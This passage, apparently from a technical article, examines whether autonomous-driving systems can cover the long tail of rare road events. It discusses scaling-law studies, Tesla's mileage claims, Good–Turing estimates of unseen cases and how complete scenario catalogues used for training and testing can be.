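| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 10^20 times more | 10^40 times more |
| 0.28 | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | about 10^7 times more | about 2 × 10^14 times more |
| 0.37 | Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3 × 10^5 times more | about 9 × 10^10 times more |

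None of these figures is a forecast for cars, though even the smallest would be a daunting target for a company that already has millions of miles of driving. The Chinchilla exponents describe how quickly text-prediction loss approaches its floor, not how quickly a vehicle's failure rate falls, so the figures of 10^20 and 10^40 should not count as evidence about driving.

*Driving The Long Tail* presents β = 1.25 as giving the exponent seen in practice, but with the correction, an exponent of 0.28 would need a β of about 2.3. In any case, heavy tails may not be why language models scale slowly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law improvement even in data with no power-law structure. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponents from how strongly words depend on earlier words.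 According to *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), a Zipf distribution of features sets the exponent in classification tasks but not in next-word prediction.

### The case for scale

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agrees that the tail is long but expects a large enough fleet to cover it. In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised self-driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." A year before that, Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had praised crowd-sourced mileage data as a sign of exponential improvement and promised an unsupervised version in Texas that year. By the end of September 2025, customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which a human must supervise. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another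 Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) notes that Musk gave his estimate just after Nvidia announced its own work on autonomous driving, when Tesla's supporters were arguing that Nvidia would be far behind on real-world training.

Tesla reached the 10 billion miles within months. Carscoops put the total at 10.03 billion, including more than 3.7 billion in cities, and growing by about 29 million a day. At that pace, the next 10 billion would take less than a year. But Tesla had still not launched an unsupervised version, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in May that the launch target had moved to the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. Electrek notes that Musk had previously suggested 6 billion miles would be enough.

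The threshold was only a rough estimate, so missing the target does not show that collecting more data fails. The mileage counter measures how far customers have driven with the software on, not how much data Tesla has trained on. On Koopman's assumptions, 10 billion miles would completely fix his first system but improve his second by only about 10%.

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with supervised FSD, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Electrek says experts have long criticised the company's method. The figure also depends on human supervisors, who can step in during rare events, so it can't show how the software would handle those events alone.

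Published experiments provide more careful evidence for the benefits of scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo to predict how nearby road users will move, using a dataset of 447,000 hours of human driving. As the team increased computing power, data and model size together, prediction loss fell roughly as a power law. The team then adapted the models to drive in simulation, counting a failure when a model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. These failures fell in a similar way, and Baniodeh and colleagues see scale as a key way to improve driving.

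They also found that the best driving model for a given computing budget is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest that driving models need more data to capture less common behaviour. However, their loss curve flattens towards a minimum. The cause could be real unpredictability in traffic, the limited dataset, or information lost before it reaches the model.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, had less encouraging results at Nvidia. Their models turn camera images directly into a driving path, and the team trained them on between 16 and 8,192 hours of data. The main measure was the distance between where a model expected the car to be three seconds later and where the human driver actually took it. The error fell towards a floor with an exponent of about 0.4. From 8,192 hours, they estimated the extra driving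 needed for further gains:

| Reduction in error | Additional hours |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

Under the same fit, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%. Part of the remaining error comes from the model, because a larger network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match what the smaller one had achieved with 8,192. As data was added, performance also improved faster for staying in lane, which made up about 92% of the data, than for changing lanes, which made up 3%.

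When Naumann and colleagues let the models steer in a highway simulator, the distance between failures levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Rare events can't explain this, because the main challenge was staying in lane in light traffic. The researchers attribute it partly to the car's own small errors, which take it into positions that human drivers seldom reach. A million more hours of good driving might contain few examples of how to recover from those positions.

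Neither study shows what happens to the rarest dangers, because both measure performance across many scenes. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. A model could fail on this scene every time, and its average loss would barely change because the scene is so rare. The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026).

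### How heavy is the real tail?

None of this work measures the tail of dangerous events on real roads. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and the values of β in the Mobileye analysis are illustrations. Words in text are easy to count, and *Learning Curve Theory* found that a power law fitted a word-learning curve reasonably well but not perfectly. Road events are harder to count because someone must first decide whether a fallen motorcyclist and a fallen cyclist are the same kind of event.

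In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, Adams (1984) studied faults that customers had found in IBM's software. Roughly a third were so rare that a single user would run into a given one less than once in 5,000 years. Fixing such a fault does almost nothing for any one user, much like a fix in Koopman's second system. Adams's result makes a heavy tail of driving failures plausible, but it doesn't show how heavy the tail is, because roads keep producing new situations while a program contains a finite number of faults.

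A driving log can still give a clue about how varied the surprises are. If engineers recorded the first 1,000 surprises in each of Koopman's systems without fixing any, each kind would appear about ten times in the first log, while nearly every surprise in the second would be of a new kind.

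## Can the share of unseen cases be estimated from the data?

In Koopman's two logs of 1,000 surprises, the number of kinds that appear only once would probably be zero for the first system and about 990 for the second. Engineers can use such counts to estimate how much is missing from the data, even if they can't list it.

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared in the data. If p(x) is the probability of kind x, then

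M = the sum of p(x) over every kind x that is absent from the sample

A missing mass of 0.04% means that about 4 in every 10,000 new recordings will show a kind of event that is not in the data. Observed frequencies alone can't give this figure, because the observed frequency of every missing kind is zero.

### Counting the kinds seen once

Let n be the number of recordings and N₁ the number of singletons, the kinds that appear in exactly one recording. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is N₁/n.

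This works because, if one recording is removed at random, the chance that its kind no longer appears among the rest is N₁/n, the share of recordings that are singletons. The next recording will come from the same source as the removed one, so it has about the same chance of being of a new kind.

If a kind has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once in n recordings is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the estimate's average value, the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is also the expected missing mass of a sample of n − 1 recordings. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by less than 1/n.

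The method comes from wartime codebreaking. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000) that German naval operators picked three-letter sequences from a book as part of the key for their Enigma machines. They tended to reuse some entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely it was that an operator had used the current entry before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

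If a fleet has recorded a million clips, and 400 kinds of event appear in only one clip each, the estimated share of unseen cases is 400/1,000,000, or 0.04%. If the fleet records another million clips, about 400 of them should show kinds of event that the first million lacked.

The formula correctly gives about 99% for the second of Koopman's logs. It most likely gives zero for the first, where the expected missing mass is only about 0.004%.

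### How far off can the estimate be?

An estimate of 0.04% is of little use if its error could be larger than that. McAllester and Schapire proved a guarantee that holds whatever the kinds and their probabilities are. With probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ N₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n)

The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million clips and larger than the estimate. With the constants included, the margin is 0.92% at 95% confidence. The guarantee therefore limits the missing mass only to below 0.96%, or up to 9,600 clips a day, compared with the estimated 400.

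The margin is so wide because it depends only on n and has to cover the worst case. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the typical (root-mean-square) error is largest when there are about 1.17n equally common kinds, where it reaches 0.78/√n, or about 0.08% here. No other method could do much better across all distributions, since *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case error of any estimator is at least about 0.04% for a sample of this size. But in Skorski's worst case, 43% of the probability would be missing and a million clips would contain about 426,000 singletons, so a team that has found 400 is clearly not in that situation.

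A better guarantee uses the counts. Suppose the million clips contain 2,000 kinds, of which 400 appear once and 160 appear twice. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, show that the typical error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here the error is √720 in a million, or 0.0027%, which is about 7% of the estimate. Their 95% confidence interval is wider, from 0.030% to 0.065%. It also holds for any distribution, so the team can say with reasonable confidence that it will see between 300 and 650 clips of new kinds a day.

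More elaborate formulas are only slightly more accurate than Good–Turing. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that Good–Turing is the first term of a longer expression that also uses the numbers of kinds seen twice, three times and so on. The full expression is almost unbiased but varies too much from sample to sample to be practical. They used a genetic algorithm to search for better combinations of the counts, and those it found had about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

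### No method works for every distribution

These guarantees limit the absolute error, but for safety the relative error often matters more. A missing mass of one in a million is very different from one in 100 million, even though the two differ by less than 0.0001 percentage points. Absolute error is also too easy a test. Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that an estimator that always returns zero would eventually pass, because the missing mass itself shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

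Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator of the unseen share can achieve good relative accuracy for every distribution, however large the sample. In their example, the chance that a clip shows anything other than ordinary driving is 1/n² in one world and 1/(100n²) in another. A sample of n clips will almost certainly show only ordinary driving in both worlds, so any estimator must give the same estimate for both. The true values differ by a factor of 100, so that estimate is wrong by a factor of at least 10 in one of them.

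In that example the worlds change with the size of the sample. The full theorem is stronger, because a single fixed world defeats the estimator again and again as the sample grows. The construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with a list of kinds in which each is half as likely as the one before.
2. Split each kind after the first into a pair, with a quarter of its probability going to one member and three-quarters to the other. The estimator does not know which member got which.
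3. At certain sample sizes, there is a small but fixed chance that the sample contains every kind up to the first member of some pair and nothing beyond it.
4. The missing mass is then 1.4 times larger if that first member was the less likely one. The sample looks the same either way, so the estimator gives one answer for both.
5. Choose the split that the estimator handles badly, and repeat with the next pair.

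The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that estimates are usually bad. The published proof establishes only that the estimator has a greater than 0.01% chance of being off by more than 0.01%. Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no serious attempt to improve those constants.

### Heavy tails are easier to measure

The distributions in the proof have light tails, so the probabilities of successive kinds fall very quickly. If each kind is half as likely as the one before, a sample contains only about 1.4 singletons on average, whether it has a thousand clips or a billion. The Good–Turing estimate then depends on one or two clips, and sometimes on none. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012), in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*, showed that for some distributions of this type the estimate keeps returning to exactly zero while unseen kinds still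 have some probability.

They also proved that the method works for heavy tails. If the probability of the i-th most common kind falls roughly as i^(−β), as in the Mobileye analysis, the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as the sample grows. The number of singletons keeps rising with the sample size n, roughly as n^(1/β), so there are always singletons to count. Mossel and Ohannessian describe this growth as the key condition, and some tails lighter than a power law also meet it.

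Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, found that under a power law the relative error in the estimated share of unseen cases shrinks as n^(−1/(2β)), and that no estimator can improve on this rate. With β = 1.25, a hundred times more data makes the estimate about six times more accurate, compared with about three times for the lighter tail of β = 2. A heavier tail therefore makes the share of unseen cases easier to estimate, even though it is very hard to encounter all of those cases by driving.

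Nobody can confirm from a finite log that the unseen part of the tail follows a power law. A team can check whether the number of singletons is still increasing as the data grow, and use the interval from Ben-Hamou and colleagues, which needs no assumption about the tail. A log with no singletons can still be incomplete, even though it looks the most reassuring. If the million clips contained 2,000 kinds and no singletons, the estimated missing mass would be zero, but the interval would still extend to 0.025%.

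### One named kind of event

A team may also ask about a particular event, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road. If the event has probability p per clip, the chance of not seeing it in n independent clips is about e^(−np), which drops below 5% when np exceeds 3. So if the event has never appeared, the team can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most 3/n, a bound called the rule of three. McAllester and Schapire use a looser inequality of the same type, which would give 6/n.

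For a million clips the limit is 3 in a million. If those clips show no fallen motorcyclists, a fleet recording a million clips a day could still meet up to three a day. The named kind of event can also be broad, such as any fatal crash. Showing with the same confidence that the rate of fatal crashes is below one per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without one.

The rule requires no assumption about the tail, but someone has to name the event first. A team also can't get a useful figure for the missing mass by applying the rule to each missing kind and adding up the results, because it doesn't know how many missing kinds there are. Just 1,000 of them, with a limit of 3 in a million each, would add up to 0.3%.

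### How many new kinds will more driving reveal?

The missing mass concerns the next clip. Planning a longer recording campaign raises a different question, which statisticians first studied with butterflies. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, use his table to illustrate a formula that I. J. Good and George Toulmin published in 1956. For a further sample t times as large as the first, the expected number of new species is

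tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − …

With t = 1 this is 118 − 74 + 44 − …, which comes to 75.

The formula works well up to t = 1 but breaks down soon after, because the powers of t grow quickly. For six more years of trapping, t is 3, and the six species that Corbet caught 15 times each would add 6 × 3^15, or about 86 million, to the forecast. Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that many of the errors cancel. This extends the forecast to values of t proportional to log n, and they prove that no method can forecast further for all distributions.

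Log n grows very slowly. If we ignore constant factors and allow a typical error of 10% of the number of new clips, a million clips support a forecast for about three million more. To extend the forecast to six times the existing data, the team would need to start with a trillion clips.

Longer forecasts need an assumption about the tail. For tails that follow a power law, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recommends a simple formula. If the data contain K kinds, and α is the share of them that are singletons, the expected number of new kinds is K((1 + t)^α − 1). In the example, K is 2,000 and α is 400/2,000 = 0.2. The next million clips should then reveal about 300 new kinds, fewer than the 400 clips that show them, because some kinds turn up more than once. To find 2,000 new kinds, the fleet would need 32 times as much data as it has now. This figure is reliable only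 if the same power law continues through the unseen part of the tail.

### Clips from the same drive

All these formulas treat recordings as independent draws, but clips from one drive are not. Suppose each rare event lasts long enough to appear in three consecutive clips. Then every recorded kind appears at least three times, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, even if the fleet has encountered each kind only once. Counting encounters instead of clips would fix this particular error.

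Eriksson suggests a more general solution, which treats everything caught in one day as a single observation. Butterflies of the same species cluster together, so independence is more plausible between days of trapping than between individual butterflies. The method allows any dependence within an observation, as long as there is a limit on how many species one observation can contain. Without a limit, prediction can be hopeless. For example, if all the animals live in one cave, an expedition finds either all of them or none. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) offers a version for samples that each show several features, with a confidence interval for any sample size. For fleets, one such sample could be a whole drive.

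The recordings must also come from the driving that the estimate is meant to describe. A team that records only on dry days gets an estimate that applies only to dry days. An estimate from last year's clips doesn't cover a type of scooter that went on sale this year.

### Who decides what counts as a kind?

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require a list of kinds in advance, but someone must decide whether two clips show the same kind. If the only labels are "vehicle", "person" and "other", a million clips will contain no singletons (kinds seen only once), and the estimate is 0%. If the labels are so detailed that every clip is unique, the estimate is 100%. Both estimates are correct for their labels. The figure of 0.04% is therefore meaningless without the labelling rules, and two companies can't compare their figures unless they use the same rules.

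The lack of a complete list of case types also affects this estimate, because it counts only the types that the labelling rules distinguish. If the rules ignore clothing colour, a person in a yellow raincoat is counted like any other pedestrian and adds nothing to the estimate.

Measuring distance avoids the need for categories. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) counts a new item as unseen if it is further than a chosen distance from everything in the sample. The estimate is then the share of recordings that have no other recording within that distance. Someone still has to choose the distance and the quantities used to measure it. Many quantities can also combine in so many ways that the sample fills the space very slowly.

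### Severity

Missing mass measures how often new kinds will appear, not how much harm they will do. The 400 new clips a day might all show unusual garden ornaments, or one might show a child under a parked car. Missing mass is also not a failure rate, because a model may handle many new kinds correctly and fail on some old ones.

A partial remedy is to count only the singletons that matter. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) applies Good–Turing to a chosen set of "interesting" items, and the bias is again at most 1/n. If experts judge 12 of the 400 singletons to be dangerous, unseen dangerous kinds would make up an estimated 12 clips in a million. But an estimate from 12 singletons is much less precise than one from 400, and for the worst events there may be no singletons to count.

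### Software testing and classifiers

Software testers can satisfy some of these assumptions by design. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the method to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs and runs another program on them. The "species" might be the branches of code that an input reaches, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that one input can belong to several species. The computer records which branches ran, so the labels are not in dispute, and a simple fuzzer can draw its inputs independently.

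If the fuzzer has not yet found an error, the first error it finds will be something new. The chance that the next input exposes an error is therefore no larger than the chance that it reveals something new, which Good–Turing estimates. Böhme uses this estimate as an upper bound on the residual risk. With a million inputs, 400 singletons and no errors, the bound is about 0.04%.

When a tester would recognise any error, the rule of three gives a much lower limit for the same run, 3 in a million. Good–Turing also estimates how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to explore. Both figures describe the fuzzer's inputs, which may differ greatly from what users type. The first-error argument is harder to apply to a perception model, because such a model usually has known errors on familiar kinds of object.

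Roos, Grünwald and colleagues use missing mass to study how classifiers perform on cases absent from their training set. A classifier's overall error rate is an average of its error rates on seen and unseen cases, weighted by how common each group is. When the missing mass is large, the overall rate mostly reflects unseen cases. When it is 0.04%, getting every unseen case wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points.

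## Can a catalogue of driving scenarios be complete?

Engineers working on automated driving usually sort recordings using a scenario catalogue, a list of categories such as "cut-in" or "approaching a slower vehicle". They use catalogues mainly to choose tests, but a category that nobody thought to list is also likely to be missing from the training data requirements.

Engineers need to group driving scenarios into categories because the number of concrete scenarios is unlimited. A van that cuts in 20 metres ahead and one that cuts in 20.1 metres ahead are different scenarios, so no test programme can include them all. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses two requirements from earlier work, that a useful measure of coverage should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Counts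 of kilometres or concrete scenarios meet neither requirement because they have no upper limit, but a finite list of categories can meet both.

Regulators have similar reasons. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which drafts international vehicle regulations, has proposed a safety assessment framework that requires test scenarios to adequately cover the ODD. De Gelder and colleagues add that experts must be able to understand the results and explain them to the public.

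Someone must still choose the speeds and distances to test within each category. UN Regulation 157 requires automated systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, describes a method that treats the range containing 99% of a parameter's values as reasonably foreseeable. The most extreme 1% then count as unforeseeable, regardless of how dangerous they are.

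### How engineers build a catalogue

Experts can write a catalogue from experience or take it from crash records. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, mention the crash types in the US database of fatal accidents and the three-digit accident codes of German insurers. They find such lists hard to check for completeness because nobody has formally recorded the assumptions behind them. Crash records also describe how human drivers fail. People seldom mistake a yellow raincoat for a road sign, so a crash catalogue is unlikely to include that failure.

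PEGASUS, a German project, recorded highway traffic and built a catalogue of scenarios in which another road user forces the automated car to avoid a collision. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the project aimed to replace testing by distance driven with systematic variation of each scenario's parameters, in simulation, on proving grounds and on the road. The catalogue covers only highways and safety-relevant encounters with other road users.

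StreetWise, a project of the Dutch research organisation TNO, finds scenarios in recorded driving by applying rules to what each vehicle is doing. Its main goal, according to a master's thesis Celin wrote there, is to collect every scenario an automated vehicle may encounter in everyday traffic.

*scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024), a database from RWTH Aachen University, extends the approach to city intersections. Its software divides each recorded drive into stretches, such as one crossing of an intersection, then labels the relations between pairs of road users, such as one following another or crossing its path. It found 59,253 of these "base scenarios" in 13,499 recorded paths at four intersections. The team checked 150 at random and found no errors, but by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 2%, or nearly 1,200 wrong labels.

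No single database contains every driving scenario, so the European SUNRISE project has developed a common interface for searching several of them. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) presents this as one way to cover more of an operational design domain (ODD).

### Two kinds of coverage

De Gelder and colleagues propose two types of coverage measure. Type I measures relative completeness, which is how much of a list based on the ODD appears in the collected scenarios. Type II tests the list itself by measuring how much of the recorded driving the catalogue describes. It uses recordings because nobody can check the list against all real-world driving.

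For type I, software assigns each scenario to a category and adds tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in front in the left lane". Suppose there are K categories and G tags, and N(g, k) is the number of scenarios in category k that carry tag g. If a team wants at least n examples of every combination,

Coverage(n) = [sum of min(n, N(g, k)) over every tag g and category k] / (n × G × K)

The minimum stops a common combination from making up for a rare one. With n = 10, a combination that occurs 100,000 times counts as 10, and one that occurs four times counts as 4.

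De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and found over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories. Their 18 tags described the type, position, relative speed and manoeuvre of the surrounding vehicles, which gave 180 combinations. The rarest combination occurred 12 times, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. Nine combinations occurred fewer than 100 times, and coverage for n = 100, calculated from the published counts, is about 97%. None of the tags concerned weather, lighting or the road surface, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how well the data cover those conditions.

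For type II, the researchers found that at least one category applied in about 75% of the moments in the recordings. In the remaining moments, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted any of the 10 descriptions. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the car whose viewpoint the scenario takes), would raise the figure to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also achieve 100%.

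A stricter version counts vehicles instead of moments. A nearby vehicle is covered only if it plays a main part in some scenario. This score reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. Vehicles two lanes away did not play a main part in any category, so a moment can count as covered even though the catalogue leaves out some of the traffic.

Errors in the software can also raise type II coverage, because a scenario it detects by mistake still counts as covering that moment of the recording. The two types of coverage are hard to raise together, because describing more of the recordings takes more categories, including rare ones, and each new category adds combinations that need examples.

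### Coverage and completeness

The researchers distinguish "completeness" from a high coverage score, but they don't agree on what it means. De Gelder and colleagues use coverage to describe breadth and completeness to describe whether details are missing. A database that included every type of cut-in but omitted the vehicles' speeds would have high coverage but low completeness. Data managers use the word in a similar way, to mean that no fields are blank.

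Glasmacher and colleagues call a catalogue sufficiently complete for a particular use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. By this definition, a catalogue is either sufficiently complete or not, whereas coverage is a matter of degree. De Gelder and colleagues note in their 2025 review that the definition leaves "adequately" undefined. They also find that completeness is the least discussed of the six kinds of scenario measure they cover.

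Relevance also depends on the system, so a catalogue for a car that uses only radar can leave out colours. Schuldes and colleagues therefore say that nobody can argue that a whole database is complete unless they know what it will be used for.

Glasmacher and colleagues set out such an argument for one catalogue. They divide the claim that it is complete into smaller claims about roads, moving objects, weather and so on. For each smaller claim, they look for evidence that something is missing, such as a recorded situation that fits no category. They found no such situation in the data from the four intersections, where at least one base scenario applied in every second of the recordings.

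They also require the detection rules to say what something is, not what it isn't. If a catalogue divides road users into vehicles and non-vehicles, everything fits, including things nobody has thought of. By this standard, "no leading vehicle" is a doubtful way to close a gap in the catalogue, because it applies to both an empty road and a road with a mattress on it.

The method is a sound way to find gaps, but this demonstration is narrow. Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that four intersections are far from enough for a reasonable ODD. They also assumed a system that responds only to the movements of other road users, and they excluded perception problems, so a detail like a yellow raincoat can't be relevant in their analysis.

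### The same data can score 100% or 26%

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) measured how much a score depends on the list. They ran 100 five-minute simulated drives with up to 200 vehicles, treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car, and obtained 113,767 segments of driving. They then used logical rules to check each segment for features such as a stop sign, heavy traffic or a crossing pedestrian.

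The features form a tree, which rules out some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road. Each combination that the tree allows is a scenario class, and coverage is the share of these classes that appear in the data. The researchers calculated it for different parts of the tree:

| Features on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, signs and the car's own driving | 100% |
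| Environment and traffic density | 97% |
| Relations with moving road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and moving road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The segments are the same in every row. With all the features, 3,702 classes never appeared, too many to inspect. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found five. One was a stop sign in heavy traffic, which is ordinary on real roads, so its absence points to a gap in the simulated drives. The 26% figure is harder to interpret because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of possible classes, and some of the missing ones may be impossible.

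The observed classes had a long tail. In the fourth row of the table, 15 of the 175 classes accounted for three-quarters of the segments.

### Ruling out a missing category

In 2019 Hauer and colleagues proposed a way to decide when a dataset is large enough to reveal any missing category. They based it on the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random coupons a person must draw to own at least one of each type. Here the coupons are scenario categories. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, explain the procedure:

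1. Estimate the frequency of each known category from the data.
2. Add one imaginary category with an assumed frequency, such as 1 in 1,000, and reduce the others in proportion so that the total is still 1.
3. In a computer simulation, draw scenarios at random until every category has appeared, including the imaginary one.
4. Repeat this many times and find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs.

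If a dataset contains at least that many scenarios, the method gives 95% confidence that the dataset includes every category more common than 1 in 1,000.

Hauer and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and needed 2,991 scenarios with 15 categories and 3,001 with 45. Both are almost exactly the 3,000 that the rule of three gives for the imaginary category alone. The known categories were presumably common enough to appear well before the 3,000th scenario, which would explain why their number seemed to make little difference.

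Roßberg and colleagues, from a technical university in Ingolstadt and the carmaker Audi, found that it can matter a great deal. They used the highD recordings and let a neural network create the categories. The network compressed three seconds of movement by up to nine vehicles into a short code, replaced that code with the nearest entry in a fixed "codebook", and approximately reconstructed the original movements from the entry. Each entry therefore acts as a category. The team trained networks with 64, 128 and 256 entries, and the largest network used 253 of its 256.

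| Assumed frequency of the missing category | Scenarios needed with 64 categories | With 128 | With 253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The training set had 9,841 scenarios. At an assumed frequency of 1 in 1,000, the same recordings pass with 64 categories but fail with 128 or 253.

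Most of the extra scenarios seem to be needed for categories already in the dataset. If a category has a single example among 9,841, its estimated frequency is about 1 in 10,000. Drawing it again with 95% confidence takes about 29,500 attempts, close to the 29,986 in the table, even though the team already has an example. About 3,000 scenarios would be enough for the imaginary category alone, however many categories are known. The larger figure is therefore better evidence that some known categories have too few examples than that an unknown one is missing.

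In another way, the method is too lenient, because it adds only one imaginary category. Suppose 50 categories each occur, on average, once in 1,000 scenarios. A sample of 3,000 scenarios has a 95% chance of including any particular category, but a 92% chance of missing at least one of the 50.

The category frequencies also differ from those in real traffic, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that keeping lane, changing left and changing right each made up about a third. Drivers mostly keep their lane, so a category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 in this training set could be much rarer or more common on the road. The assumed frequency of the missing category isn't based on data either. At 1 in 100,000, the training set fails with every codebook, and the method doesn't establish which threshold is safe. The numbers are also approximate, because the team ran 100,000 simulations,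 while the formula required trillions for the desired precision.

A more basic difficulty is that the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category. It would do this even for a completely new kind of event, unless someone set a maximum distance for a match.

Using fewer categories makes the test easier to pass but groups unlike scenarios together. Roßberg and colleagues measured this by checking whether scenarios in the same category led to the same manoeuvre. A category scores 0 if all its scenarios led to the same manoeuvre and about 1.58 if they were split evenly among three manoeuvres. The average score on new data was 0.56 with 64 categories and 0.35 with 253. They found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories, so a developer who needs to pass could simply choose a small one.

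### When new categories stop appearing

Another approach is to keep recording and check whether anything new appears. The review by de Gelder and colleagues describes a 2020 study in which Hartjen and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in their recordings. The count should rise quickly and then level off, a pattern called saturation. Hartjen and colleagues also compared the distribution of manoeuvres in part of the data with the distribution in all of it. If the two are nearly the same, the latest recordings have barely changed the distribution.

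Neither measure gives a percentage, because nobody knows the level at which the count would settle. In 2023 Glasmacher and colleagues estimated that level by assuming that coverage follows a cumulative Weibull curve. Each scenario covers a small region in a space of parameters such as speed and deceleration, and the curve predicts how much of that space all possible scenarios would cover. The resulting percentage depends on the assumed curve and reaches 100% only with infinite data.

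In their later study of the four intersections, Glasmacher and colleagues found that the number of base scenario types and the range of starting speeds both levelled off. They also found that different parameters need different amounts of data. A team that tracks only the number of types might therefore stop recording before it has seen enough variation within them.

A curve can also look flat when there is a long tail of rare kinds. Suppose a car meets the same 50 common sequences every week and, about once per million miles, one of the 100,000 rare surprises in Koopman's second system. The count of different kinds seen would soon reach 50 and then rise by about one every million miles. After 100,000 miles the curve would almost certainly look flat, with nearly all the rare kinds still unseen.

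### What a score of 100% establishes

A score of 100% means that, according to the labels, the data contain the required number of examples of every item on a stated list. Anyone with the list, the labels and the data can check this. A score of 100% is a useful minimum for training data, but it doesn't show that the model has learned from the examples or that the list contains everything that matters. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a measure similar to type I for the road situations in a route planner's training data.

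Some scores also don't account for combinations of parameters. The 2025 review describes a measure that treats each continuous parameter separately, so a dataset could get a perfect score without containing any fast cut-ins at close range.

Averages can hide larger gaps. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates scenario generators with an "ODD Coverage Score", the average of six marks between 0.1 and 1. A generator with the lowest mark for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and full marks elsewhere, would still score 85%. The score has no separate mark for weather or lighting.

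Newer tools can count scenarios with less computation, but they still need a list of what to count. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label driving scenes using data that the car's perception software has already computed. The small model learns from a larger model's labels, so it can inherit that model's mistakes. The list has 95 types of traffic conflict from a US study of human drivers, and a problem outside those types would receive no label.

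These limits matter in practice. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding recorded and generated scenarios to their collections, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

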